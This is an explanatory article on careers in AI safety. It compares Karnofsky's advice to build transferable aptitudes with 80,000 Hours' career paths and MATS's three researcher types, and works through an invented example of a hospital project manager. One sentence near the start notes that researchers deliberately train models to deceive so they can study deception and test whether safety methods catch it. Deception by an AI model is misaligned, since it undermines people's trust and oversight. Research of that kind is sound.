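# Building transferable aptitudes or targeting a specific career path in AI safety

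## What it means to build aptitudes or to target a path

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm could come from a system that pursues aims its makers never intended, from people who misuse a system that works as designed, or from a country or company that gains too much power by owning the best one. The best-known part of the field is alignment research, in which researchers try to build powerful systems without unintended aims. Some researchers deliberately train a model to deceive people, much as medical researchers give mice cancer, to learn what kind of training produces deception and whether existing safety methods would stop it.

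Many of the jobs involve no research. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a list on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, also includes security specialists who stop thieves from copying a powerful model, government advisers, campaign staff, forecasters and non-technical employees of AI companies. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that many of the organisations 80,000 Hours surveys are short of people for operations, meaning management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Communications and policy were also short-staffed.

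Someone who wants to work in AI safety can start by building an aptitude or by choosing a career path. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that help a person have more impact later. Having a year's living costs saved, for example, can let an accountant risk a badly paid job at a new charity. An aptitude is a form of career capital, a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and use in many others. A person can learn management at a software firm, for example, and use it at a research institute. A career path is a planned route to a particular kind of role working on a particular problem, such as becoming a researcher who tests new AI models for dangerous abilities.

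### Karnofsky's proposal

The case for starting with the aptitude comes mainly from Karnofsky. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Karnofsky (2021) wrote *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* for people who believe that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is among the most important things anyone can do now. Many longtermists work on AI or on preventing engineered pandemics, because either could permanently ruin that future. Karnofsky later explained that he wrote for this group because his own work had moved into this area and because he thought it the most frustrating one in which to choose a career. Neither of his main arguments depends on longtermism,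 so readers who worry about AI for more immediate reasons can use both.

Karnofsky set his approach against that of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that tended to recommend paths. In 2026 it still lists AI governance and policy, technical safety research, AI security and AI hardware among its AI-focused paths. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder at the time of the post, so this was a disagreement among colleagues. In its introduction to a podcast interview with him about the post, 80,000 Hours said it recommended paths partly because people seem to want the most concrete advice they can get. Karnofsky objected that people often can't act on such advice. They aim for a job at a particular sort of organisation, don't get an offer, and have to guess which other job might eventually lead there. He suggested that they choose instead among aptitudes such as managing projects, doing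 research and communicating ideas, because almost anyone can find some job that exercises one of these. He described nine aptitudes in all, with signs of progress for each.

In the interview, Karnofsky illustrated the difference with two project managers. One hopes to learn the skills to get a project management job at an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. The other only wants to find out whether he is good at project management and get better at it. Twenty years later, those organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company has an unusual new job that requires a good manager and carries some influence over important decisions. Either of them could do it. Karnofsky's point was that the second manager had spent those years working out whether he was good at project management or should switch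 to something else, which was a question he could answer.

### Why start with the aptitude?

One argument for building aptitudes is that they give a person better feedback. Whether she gets a job on a given path depends a good deal on who happens to be hiring, so if four AI safety organisations reject her, she learns little about whether she would be good at the work, and even less about what to do next. She can test an aptitude without a job offer from the field, for example by managing people at any growing company, or by researching a hard question in her evenings and publishing the answer. Colleagues with no interest in AI can tell her how she is doing. Karnofsky also thinks this evidence stays useful for longer. A project manager who keeps winning promotions will probably go on improving, whereas a good first year of a twenty-year plan is weak evidence about how year fifteen will go.

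The claim about vacancies is hard to dispute, but the claim about prediction has much less support. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why aptitudes should be easier to judge than paths, Karnofsky replied that he wasn't really sure. He had imagined himself starting out under each approach and found it easier to see what he would learn from year to year under one of them. The test is also limited, because success in a job is good evidence of fit for the aptitude but no evidence that AI safety organisations want more people who have it. Karnofsky warned readers of the post that his framework wouldn't make it any easier to get the jobs they wanted.

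He also argued, in answer to the common question of which aptitude has the highest impact, that variance within aptitudes "probably mostly swamps variance between them". An outstanding communicator will likely do more good than a researcher who is barely holding on to a job, even if research is in principle the more valuable activity. He thinks employers want incredible candidates far more than great ones, and great ones far more than good ones. People who are good at their work also get to know others who are good at theirs, which leads to opportunities they couldn't have planned for.

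He had put the same thought as a formula years before. In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell*, which dates from about 2013, he proposed

social impact = E × S

where E is how effective a person is at the job and S is how much good each unit of that effectiveness does. Some invented numbers show how it works. A woman expects to be three times as effective at running organisations as at research, and she guesses that a unit of research does twice as much good as a unit of management. Management wins by three to two. If she guessed ten to one in favour of research, research would win easily, provided that she could trust the guess. Karnofsky thinks she usually can't. Estimates of S have enormous error bars, so she should pull hers most of the way back towards one to one. Her estimate of E comes from work she has actually done and needs less correction.

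This argument therefore depends more on how much of the difference in S between jobs a person can foresee than on how large that difference really is. Karnofsky acknowledged from the start that some differences are obvious, such as that selling tobacco is worse than raising money for a great charity. But he called the choice between working in software and raising funds for nonprofits too vexed to be worth settling.

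AI is a difficult case because Karnofsky believes that it may decide how the whole future goes. If he is right, surely S differs hugely between AI work and most other work, and people can already see that. When Wiblin raised this, Karnofsky answered that someone with two exciting offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI one, even if it is less exciting. But he would choose a job in which the person would learn fast over an AI job that was dull, taught little and came with mediocre colleagues. He also limited his advice to the aptitudes on his own list, rather than telling people to be excellent at anything. He picked those aptitudes because they seemed useful, and said that plenty of others are far less likely to lead anywhere good. He would tell nearly anyone who wants a lot of impact to go into AI research rather than professional basketball, except someone who would be the league's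 most valuable player but would barely finish a doctorate in AI.

The proposal also has a fallback for people who build an aptitude but never find a job that applies it directly to the problem they care about. Karnofsky thinks they can still do a lot by donating, by spreading ideas among people who respect them, and above all by staying ready to switch. Staying ready is hard because a successful person in mid-career may have to accept a large pay cut and move to a strange organisation at short notice. That takes savings, some psychological preparation and enough contact with the field not to be new to it.

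### Earlier versions of the idea

Karnofsky had done something like this himself before he recommended it. After college he worked at two hedge funds, and he chose the second because he thought it would make him better at understanding the world and making predictions. GiveWell began when he tried to give away some of his earnings and found that nobody had compared charities in a way he could use.

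In January 2014, Karnofsky gave what may be his best reason for choosing a skill before a cause. It is easy to change causes but hard to change roles, he argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*. A great salesperson can leave a tobacco company to raise funds for a charity, but she would struggle to become great at a very different skill. It makes sense, then, to settle on the skill early and choose the cause later, when she will know more and the most pressing cause may have changed. He added that most impact comes from extreme cases, such as the crop scientist Norman Borlaug, whose field few people would have picked in advance as the most important in the world.

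Karnofsky (2014), in *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice*, made the same split between developing one's talents into something of great value and choosing where to apply them. He told the callers to give more attention to the first. Most of them were early in their careers and felt that they could succeed at many things, and he wrote that he would have given very different advice to people with a different profile. In a second interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he doubted that the gap between a good crowded cause and a good uncrowded one was big enough to outweigh personal fit. The 2021 post added a list of aptitudes and ways to check one's progress, which made it possible to plan around the advice to "be good at your job".

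None of this is systematic evidence. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he looks at people who are doing great things and asks how they got there, which leaves out people who built an aptitude just as carefully but never found a use for it. Many of Wiblin's acquaintances, by contrast, had done well after going straight into work they thought important, but he suspected that his sample was skewed too. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can have well-justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and he asked readers not to make a radically different decision solely because of his advice.

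### A difference of degree

Karnofsky calls the distinction fuzzy. In the 2021 post he noted that for information security and academia, the aptitude and the path are nearly the same. He admits that his framework adds nothing to the advice that someone who wants to be an economics professor should get a doctorate in economics. Such careers have fixed stages, start early and offer newcomers plenty of people who can judge their progress, so the usual trouble with paths hardly arises. Drifting between jobs can also rule these careers out, and he remarked in the 2013 interview that his own drifting would, after a certain point, have shut him out of academia. He recommends looking at a career through several frameworks, including aptitudes.

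The two camps have since moved closer together. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) announced guides to skills such as research, communicating ideas and organisation-building, partly because of discussions with Karnofsky. In 2026, Todd told Qureshi's listeners to identify their path, but the main options he gave were operations and organisation-building, communications and policy, and technical research, all of which Karnofsky might well have called aptitudes. Karnofsky organised the Cold Takes list by type of job, though he still thought it better to build skills outside AI work than to rush into a mediocre fit.

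The job market and expected AI timelines have changed more than the theory. In 2021 few jobs dealt directly with the problems Karnofsky cared about, and he expected most of a person's impact to come decades into a career. By 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he could name 39 projects he wanted people to take on, and he thought it "insane" for someone worried about AI not even to look for a job in the field. Todd reported in 2026 that forecasters he trusts put the chance of AI beginning to automate AI research that year at about 10%. More vacancies make it easier to test a path, and shorter timelines leave people less time to find a use for an aptitude they have built.

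### The decisions, in order

A person weighing the two approaches faces roughly these decisions. Each depends on the ones before it, but someone who already has a good offer in AI safety can start at the fifth.

1. Which aptitude to try. This is only a first guess.
2. Whether the guess was right, which takes real work and candid colleagues to find out.
3. How far the skill will carry over to different tasks, and how much of the experience will survive a change of employer or occupation.
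4. Whether AI safety employers are looking for it, and what else they expect from the people they hire.
5. Whether to aim at one path from the start, as a would-be professor must.
6. How much delay or lost depth to accept in return for keeping other options open.
7. How to divide the remaining years between training and direct work. The answer depends on timelines, meaning estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most of the work that people now do.
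8. Which parts of the aptitude AI is likely to take over before they pay off.
9. What to write down as a plan, and what would be reason enough to change it.

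## Choosing a list of aptitudes to work from

A person choosing an aptitude can start from an existing list. Karnofsky described nine aptitudes in 2021 and wanted categories that people could practise in almost any job. 80,000 Hours published a new list of skills in 2026, looking for ones that would gain value as AI improves. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with senior mentors, sorts people into three types and was looking for the kinds of people that technical safety teams hire. The same person can get quite different advice from each.

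### Karnofsky's nine aptitudes

Building, running and boosting organisations is the broadest of the nine aptitudes. It covers whatever helps an organisation meet its goals, including managing people and projects, budgeting, recruiting, fundraising, accounting, running events and corporate law. People can practise at any employer that needs one of these jobs done. Karnofsky especially likes small, growing organisations, because a newcomer who takes whatever role is open often gets to try several kinds of work. People can usually move between the specialisms, though less easily in communications, finance and law.

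Software engineering and information security are nearly as easy to practise outside the field. Software engineers at AI companies work on alignment research or build the systems that other researchers study, and organisations that analyse a lot of data need them too. Karnofsky thought that almost any software job would do as training, and that talented colleagues made the training better. One commenter on his post argued that engineers at Google mostly improve existing software with Google's own tools, so someone who wants to build things from scratch would learn more at a good small start-up. Information security means keeping data safe from people who shouldn't read or change it. Some specialists research new kinds of attack, while others work out what a company needs to protect and put the defences in place. Karnofsky recommended learning information security at big technology companies,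 above all Google.

A communicator has to choose an audience before starting. Karnofsky suggests asking what type of person one understands better than most people in the field. A former army officer might answer "soldiers and defence officials". She would then look for any job that involves writing or speaking to them and getting regular feedback. The subject hardly matters at first. Journalism, public relations, blogging and podcasting are all practice for reaching a general audience.

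Political and bureaucratic work requires choosing an institution, such as a government department or the World Bank. The goal is to reach a position where one can change the institution's priorities, whereas someone with the organisation-building aptitude mostly helps an employer pursue its existing goals. Karnofsky would pick an institution whose rules he could follow happily for a long time, then take almost any job there. He is wary of starting with graduate school, because students can spend years there without learning much about the career.

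Academics have to choose a field early. After a doctorate and several publications, a professor can do useful research, advise governments, and introduce colleagues and students to neglected ideas. Karnofsky encouraged young academics to focus on succeeding by their field's usual standards, even if their first projects had little to do with the problems they cared about most.

Research, community building and entrepreneurship don't require an employer. Karnofsky used "research" to mean finding the right answers to questions that affect what people should do, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive or which projects a funder should support. A person can practise by choosing a claim, forming a view of it, publishing the reasoning and arguing with whoever replies. The work needn't be original, since writing out a familiar argument in detail often reveals flaws in it. University study helps,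 and so do jobs that involve many difficult judgement calls, such as predicting markets for an investment fund. Karnofsky considered research one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at because it takes so much self-direction.

Community builders introduce people to one another, organise meetups and recruit newcomers. They can begin in their spare time with a group they already belong to. Entrepreneurs found an organisation and build it up until it can run without them. Karnofsky advised people to take a job and look out for gaps until there is a particular organisation they badly want to create. Another commenter wasn't sure about this, because charities from the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship had done better than one would expect from that advice. A good incubator can supply the idea and the training that a would-be founder lacks. AI safety now has its own incubators, including Catalyze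 Impact, which MATS co-director Ryan Kidd has advised for years, as he told the podcast host Jacob Haimes.

Karnofsky's list is most useful to someone who hasn't settled on a kind of work, or who can't yet get a job in the field, because he suggests somewhere outside the field to practise each aptitude. The list is dated in places, since machine learning, the technology behind current AI systems, comes up only under the headings for software engineering and academia.

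### The skills that 80,000 Hours recommends in 2026

The newer list is in 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of a career guide that Benjamin Todd has revised with AI in mind. He favours skills that the most impactful jobs require, that are quick to learn relative to their usefulness, that transfer between jobs, and that AI is likely to make more valuable. The chapter sorts these skills into levels.

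Six of the skills help in practically any career: using AI to do real work, looking after oneself, personal effectiveness, making good decisions, getting on with people and learning quickly. Todd thinks it is often worth spending some months on the easiest improvements to these skills, but he doesn't expect many people to make them the main focus of a career.

Four others are just as transferable and can be a main focus:

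- Leadership and management, which includes entrepreneurship and setting an organisation's strategy.
- Operations, which the guide lists separately from management.
- Policy and political skills, which come down to knowing how government works and getting things done in it.
- Communications, from public relations and newsletters to running events.

80,000 Hours lists five specialist skills, which mostly take longer to learn: machine learning research and engineering, AI governance and strategy, cyber and information security, expertise in an emerging power such as China, and expertise in AI hardware. It chose them based on its views about which problems are most pressing and where AI is heading. Readers with other views might drop all five and still agree with including management or communications.

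80,000 Hours also keeps a simpler list on its website, which it began in 2024 with eight skills. By August 2026, *The most useful skills for making a difference* listed seven, with engineering removed. The website includes general research and software as separate skills, but the guide covers research mainly under specialisms such as machine learning and AI governance, and Todd opens the chapter by doubting whether people should still learn to code.

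Someone who already has a transferable skill will probably find the 2026 guide more useful than Karnofsky's post, because the guide suggests specialist knowledge to add. Karnofsky gives more advice on where to get practice.

### The three MATS types

Kidd and his colleagues at MATS asked 31 senior people at AI safety organisations what sort of staff they needed, and sorted the answers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Kidd explained these types in January 2026 in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

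Connectors create research agendas. They start from theoretical arguments about how AI could go wrong and work out which experiments would bear on them. Kidd's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, and he noted that connectors have typically founded their own organisations.

Iterators run the experiments that advance an existing research agenda. They are scientists as well as engineers, and they need research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Kidd's examples include Neel Nanda, who studies what goes on inside AI models.

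Amplifiers manage and support other people so that a research team can keep functioning as it grows. The nearest equivalent in the technology industry is a technical program manager, who coordinates engineers and understands their work without doing much of it. Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers are "plural, liminal and relational". They do many kinds of work, have a role between operations and research, and usually judge their results by how much other people benefit.

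These are types of worker more than skills, and the boundaries between them are loose. Kidd first named Dan Hendrycks as an Iterator but wasn't sure where to put him. The types describe technical teams best. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. He thinks the types have held up well, but he found governance jobs more nuanced. Many of those jobs resemble an Amplifier's but also require knowing how to get an idea adopted inside a government.

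The types differ in how much of their training can happen outside AI safety, which matters to someone choosing an aptitude. A future Amplifier can learn to manage people in almost any workplace, and an Iterator can learn much at a university or a software company. A Connector mostly has to learn by reasoning about AI safety itself, preferably with people who already work on it. The types are therefore a good guide for someone who has decided to join a technical safety team and wants to know which role would suit her, but a poor one for someone still wondering whether to do research at all.

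Matched by the work they cover, the three lists line up roughly like this:

| Work | Karnofsky (2021) | 80,000 Hours (2026) | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing people and projects | Organisation building | Leadership and management | Amplifier, with enough technical knowledge |
| Hiring, finance, offices | Organisation building | Operations | No type |
| Founding an organisation | Entrepreneur | Leadership and management | Often a Connector |
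| Working in government | Political and bureaucratic | Policy and political skills | Partly Amplifier |
| Explaining ideas to an audience | Communicator | Communications | No separate type |
| Bringing people together | Community building | Communications, for events | Sometimes an Amplifier |
| Answering strategic questions | Conceptual and empirical research | AI governance and strategy | Connector, if the answer opens a technical agenda |
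| Running AI experiments | Software engineering or academia | Machine learning research and engineering | Iterator |
| Protecting data and models | Information security | Cyber and information security | No type |
| Understanding China or AI chips | No heading | Emerging power; AI hardware | No type |

### How broad should an entry be?

Some of these entries are too broad to practise. "Communications" covers press officers, podcasters and aides who prepare briefings for ministers, and their daily work has little in common. Someone who decides to get better at communication still has to work out what to practise. "Writing memos for legislators" is too narrow. It is clear what to practise, but the description is almost a job, and a person who prepares for nothing else has in effect chosen a career path.

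Operations may be the worst case. Kidd complained to Haimes that for years people in effective altruism had called everything except research "operations". Under that usage, an accountant and a manager who reads machine learning papers have the same aptitude, even though neither could do the other's job and they would need to practise different things.

Broad entries also hide differences in how useful the work is. 80,000 Hours argues that because each skill on its website is so broad, the skills probably don't differ much in usefulness, so people should choose mainly by personal fit. This is reasonable advice for choosing between headings, but it doesn't help much with choosing work within one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of writing for legislators does 10 units of good and a year of writing press releases does 2, while a year of managing a research team does 9 and a year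 of running a payroll does 3. Communication and organisation-building both average 6, so the choice between them seems not to matter. Yet the better communication job does five times as much good as the worse one, and the better organisation-building job does three times as much. Someone who picks a heading by fit therefore still needs to consider usefulness when choosing work within it.

Broad aptitude categories help people find more job openings. Most mid-career people who speak to 80,000 Hours want to use the skills they have, but they often describe those skills too narrowly. A banker, for example, might look for a bank job with a social mission, although he probably knows things that would be useful in organisation-building or policy.

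It makes sense to keep a broad heading for searching and write a narrower entry for practice. Karnofsky's advice to choose an audience already helps communicators narrow theirs to some extent. "Explaining technical matters in writing to busy people who aren't specialists" is about the right breadth. Teichman learned from his interviews that AI governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos, briefs and reports. Engineers and doctors often do the same for their managers.

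### What the lists leave out

A commenter on Karnofsky's post proposed a tenth aptitude, negotiation and navigating conflicting interests. It would include knowing what one wants from a dispute, understanding what the others want even when they can't say it well, translating between groups that talk differently, and inventing new settlements. The commenter admitted to knowing barely anything about the careers involved, but gave a good example of the gap. Suppose that in 2050 a well-meaning AI company makes a breakthrough and needs ten to a hundred times its present resources to use it. People with the nine aptitudes could have founded the company, run it well, written its software, done its research and kept its secrets. The company then has to negotiate with its investors, its rivals and the American and Chinese governments, who all want different things, and none of the nine aptitudes is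 mainly about that.

Karnofsky liked the idea, but replied that he had tried to list aptitudes that people could test early and reliably build a career around, and negotiation seemed to him more of a secondary skill that people often develop as they rise in organisations or politics. That is a fair reason to leave it off a list of careers, but a weaker reason for a young person not to practise it. One of the commenter's suggestions was to practise by helping to settle everyday conflicts, which takes no seniority. Teichman's 2025 findings on governance roles also seem to support the commenter. Successful candidates differed from good analysts who struggled partly in their ability to build relationships with people who disagree, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes.

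Another reader suggested adding education and training, which combines knowing how people learn, knowing the subject and organising a course that runs smoothly. Someone else questioned whether long practice of any one aptitude was the best preparation for an emergency, arguing that some of the most useful work during the COVID-19 pandemic came from capable outsiders who dropped everything and worked intensely for a short time. Karnofsky agreed that this can happen in new and neglected areas. But he doubted that dropping everything takes practice, and he expected many of the best opportunities in a crisis to go to people who had spent years learning to run large projects or building an audience.

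80,000 Hours says that its list of skills is nowhere near comprehensive, and no list could be. It gives the example of anthropology, which it would seldom recommend. During an Ebola crisis, anthropologists turned out to be vital because they understood how burial customs might spread the disease and how to change those customs. Few people would choose to study anthropology in case that happened, but someone already trained in it would be wrong to conclude that she has nothing to offer because it isn't on the list.

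A person can also draw up her own list. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* is a 45- to 60-minute exercise that students and others early in their careers worked through at a Stanford conference on existential risk. Participants name a problem more specific than "AI safety", imagine it has been solved, and ask who was essential and what skills those people had. Next they describe the skills they would like to have in five years. They then imagine having all of those skills but no others, and say what is still missing. After listing what they are already good at, they look for easy ways to test a skill in the next few weeks.

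Starting from the problem addresses a complaint from someone who had read Karnofsky's post about six months earlier. This reader thought the post had probably done harm by encouraging a plan of carrying on much as before with a slight focus on a few aptitudes. They thought it would have been better to ask what needs to happen in the world and then learn the skills for that. But a beginner may have little idea who solves such problems, and the exercise allows only five minutes for the question, so it will probably work better after a few conversations with people in the field.

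### One person under three lists

Ellen, an invented example, manages projects at a hospital. She has spent six years getting departments to adopt new software, and she writes so clearly that colleagues bring her their reports to fix. She has read a fair amount about AI risk but can't program.

Karnofsky would probably put her under organisation building, with communication as a possible second aptitude for later. On his advice she would look for larger projects and more people to manage, perhaps at a small, fast-growing medical technology company. It wouldn't matter much yet whether the company had anything to do with AI.

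On the 2026 list, she fits management, operations and communications. That does little to narrow her choice, but it helps show what she lacks. 80,000 Hours thinks many of the highest-impact roles also require specific expertise, and sees a huge need for people who understand a technology such as AI and have policy and communication skills. AI governance would be a natural specialism for her. Few people in it have more than a couple of years' experience, so she could catch up fairly quickly. She might keep her job, start using AI in it, and study governance in the evenings.

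In the MATS scheme Ellen looks like an Amplifier, but Kidd would probably say that she isn't one yet. He told Haimes that a technical program manager who can't code will struggle on a software team, and most of the people who manage research at MATS have some academic experience. For now she would be a candidate for operations jobs. To become an Amplifier, she would have to learn enough machine learning to read papers and follow her researchers' work. Kidd thinks technical skills are harder to pick up on the job than operations skills, so she should plan to study them separately. She doesn't need a technical degree, since Kidd knows plenty of good Amplifiers who don't have one.

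Ellen could change employers, study policy or learn some machine learning, but probably not all three at once. If she doesn't know whether she is unusually good at managing people, she should follow Karnofsky, because a machine learning course won't help her find out. If she is confident that she is, and wants to work alongside researchers, the MATS description is more useful, since it identifies what a research team would find missing. The 80,000 Hours list suits her best if she would rather work in policy.

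### A test for each entry

Ellen will probably have to rewrite the entry she picks, whichever list she starts from. An entry is usable if she can practise it now, someone can judge it, and more than one kind of employer wants it.

"Communication" is too vague to work from because it doesn't tell her what to practise. "Writing memos for legislators" is specific enough, but she has no legislators to write for, and few employers outside politics would want it. "Creating AI safety research agendas" is hard to get feedback on. She could write an agenda tonight, but few people can judge it, and even they might not know for years whether it was any good.

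"Turning technical decisions into one-page briefs for non-specialists" passes. Ellen can write one for the hospital's board this month, and the board members can tell her whether they understood the choice. Government departments, think tanks and AI companies all need people who can do this. "Getting several departments to finish a shared project on time" also passes and is closer to what she already does.

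Some worthwhile aims don't belong on a list of aptitudes because only one kind of employer hires for them. For example, hardly any employers except universities are looking for a tenured philosopher. A student who wants tenure is choosing a specific career path, and should find out how many of those jobs exist before spending years preparing for one.

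## Trying an aptitude and telling whether it is going well

Ellen, the hospital project manager, has two aptitudes she can practise: turning technical decisions into one-page briefs, and getting several departments to finish a shared project. She doesn't know yet whether she is unusually good at either. She could find out by writing a brief this weekend or by taking a two-year master's degree in public policy.

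80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, another chapter of the career guide, recommends starting with the tests that take the least time. Ellen would spend two to five hours reading about the work, two hours talking to someone who does it, and two more with a friend who can give an outside view. If the option still looked good, she would spend about 20 hours on three more conversations and a book or two, and then one to four weeks on a project. She would consider an internship, a trial job or graduate study, which could take two months to two years, only after that project. She would revise her ranking of the options after each step, and stop when it no longer changed or when the time she had set aside ran out.

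### From a weekend to a full-time trial

A good weekend project is a small piece of the real work. Ellen could summarize a long report on whether governments should test AI models before release in one page, give it to two colleagues who know nothing about AI, and ask each the next day to explain the choice the government faces. Someone curious about policy could read a whole bill, or watch a parliamentary debate and see whether it holds their attention.

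A weekend is long enough to learn what the work feels like hour by hour, which people often get wrong when they imagine a career. Some skills take longer to judge. A beginner in AI research can find out in an afternoon whether she can write and debug a simple experiment, but she may need months to learn whether she has good ideas for experiments.

The next step is a part-time project with feedback from someone who has no reason to soften it. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three months of remote work, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. At 5 to 20 hours a week, a participant does roughly 65 to 250 hours of research without leaving a job or a degree. Ellen could get similar practice and feedback by organising a conference for a local AI safety group, if an experienced organiser agreed to criticise her work.

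A fellowship or a job is the biggest commitment. MATS ran a ten-week full-time fellowship in autumn 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and a new track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. Fellows can also get a second assessment at the end, when they are considered for an extension. According to *Applying to MATS*, which describes a 12-week version, about 75% continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review. Since most fellows continue, someone who doesn't get the extension learns more from the decision than someone who does. Most fellowships are for researchers, so someone trying out management will more often need an ordinary job.

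Many students skip quick tests of their aptitude and treat admission to a degree or graduate school as the test. *Can/should we define quick tests of personal skill*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this inefficient because it is late to change course by the time students reach the advanced classes that really test their ability.

### How much to trust one result

Employers have studied short tests of ability for a century, and the results give reason for caution about judging an aptitude from a single weekend. 80,000 Hours reproduces figures from a 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues, which compared people's results on selection tests with their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means a test is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Work samples, which are short graded projects like Ellen's brief, had a correlation of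 0.33. Structured interviews did best at 0.42, while unstructured interviews were at 0.19 and years of experience at only 0.07.

A correlation of 0.33 is only a little better than guessing. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a candidate in the top half on the work sample has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job. If she does four such tests with unrelated errors and her average is in the top half, her chance rises to about 69%. The need for unrelated errors is a reason to vary the task and the judge, since an impatient boss who judged all four briefs would distort the results in the same way.

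80,000 Hours notes that these studies cover only people who applied for the job, who had mostly ruled out work that obviously didn't suit them. Someone starting from a wider range of options may therefore learn more from a test than the correlations suggest. But the studies follow people for only a couple of years, and performance over a whole career is probably harder to predict. 80,000 Hours suggests that people look at how fast they are improving compared with others of similar experience, rather than how good they are now.

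### Karnofsky's signs of progress

For longer tests, Karnofsky's 2021 post describes what doing well looks like in each aptitude.

In organisation building, Karnofsky would judge a person's performance by ordinary standards, such as raises, promotions and performance reviews. He thinks one of the best signs is that the people who work most closely with her are enthusiastic about her and would give her a glowing reference, provided that they and their organisation are impressive themselves. This condition matters for Ellen because she might be the best project manager in a badly run hospital and still be mediocre. Karnofsky would have her give the employer's mission more weight once she knows her strengths and has stopped improving quickly.

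Someone in government should ask how fast she is advancing by the institution's own standards. Colleagues who have risen there can tell her, and if she knows them well enough to get an honest answer, that is also a sign that she is doing well. Karnofsky told Wiblin that peers or close contacts could probably judge her progress after about a year. He also puts unusual weight on whether the work feels sustainable, because how far people rise in government depends heavily on how long they stay and how consistently they meet expectations.

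Independent research has no promotions, so Karnofsky lists milestones for judging progress. The first is that the researcher keeps finding time for the work and producing something, which he expects many people to find the hardest. The second is that she believes she has made several points that are new, correct and reasonably important. The third is that at least several people who have thought seriously about the subject, and whose judgement she respects, agree with her. The fourth is that she is getting to know people who could plausibly lead her to funding or a job.

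Karnofsky's guess, which he calls very rough, is that someone with an excellent fit for research would mostly reach these milestones in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time schedule adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year, but he thinks it can be enough because ideas develop in the background between sessions. He counts from when a person first tries to make time for research, since a year of failing to find the time is part of the result. Because the estimate is for excellent fits, missing the milestones after a year is some evidence that a person isn't one, but much weaker evidence about whether she could become a competent researcher more slowly.

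A communicator can judge her progress by how well her communications career is going, or by whether she is building her own audience. Karnofsky thinks two to three years is enough to get a pretty good idea of either, though that is a long time for anyone who expects AI to change the job market sooner.

### Linch's objection about degrees

All this seems to assume that people who do well by conventional standards are on the right track, which Linch, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, doubted. Among the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60% of those with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them, and more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted their degrees. Linch suggested some ways to reconcile this with Karnofsky's advice. Many of these people wanted to research questions about the long-term future, where conventional success may be a weaker sign of being on the right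 track than it is in other work. Karnofsky might also have had a much higher standard in mind than completing a degree, or these people might be wrong to regret theirs.

Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant to tell people to collect impressive credentials. He is sceptical of advanced degrees by default, except for people who are confident they want a career that requires one. For organisation building, he had in mind raises, promotions and good relationships, which colleagues understand but which may mean little to a stranger reading a CV. He conceded that formal credentials do seem crucial in academia and politics.

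Max Daniel, another commenter, had praised the post for its emphasis on conventional success, but Linch's examples made him think he had described his own view badly. He suggested asking instead whether a person is learning a lot and constantly working near the limit of her ability, and whether the people around her struggle to think of anyone better at some skill. A doctoral student might meet both tests, but she might also have a poor supervisor or spend years on narrow techniques she mastered early. Daniel still thought Linch's friends were a reason to trust conventional success somewhat less.

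Linch's percentages come from one person's acquaintances, and they measure regret rather than whether the result was misleading. A woman can finish a doctorate, learn correctly that she is a good researcher, and still regret the five years because she could have learned it in one. The objection is therefore stronger against degrees as a slow way to test fit than against Karnofsky's claim that good performance is a sign of fit. It does show that "doing well" needs a definition before the test begins. Ellen might decide that a promotion counts only if the colleagues she most admires would also choose her to run their next project.

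### When a test goes badly

A bad result may have as much to do with the setting as with the person. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in industry rankings after they switched firms, which suggests that their old team was responsible for part of their success. Similarly, a manager may do badly because her predecessor left the project in chaos, or a writer because her editor wants a style that doesn't suit her.

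80,000 Hours also tells the story of Oprah Winfrey, who lost a job as a television news anchor after someone called her "unfit for TV". The story shows that early verdicts can be wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often they are, because few people write about the anchors who lost their jobs after a similar verdict that was correct.

A better approach is to change one part of the setting and try again. If Ellen's colleagues can't explain the choice in her brief, she could give the same page to two people outside the hospital. If they understand it, her colleagues may just have been too busy to read it properly. If they don't, she can write a second brief on an easier subject. If readers in three different places make the same complaint about her writing, even after she has tried to fix the problem, she has learned something about her aptitude for writing. She might still be good at other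 kinds of communication, such as speaking to an audience or interviewing people.

Karnofsky counts enjoyment as evidence too. Someone who writes excellent briefs but dreads writing them is unlikely to keep improving for ten years.

### What a rejection adds

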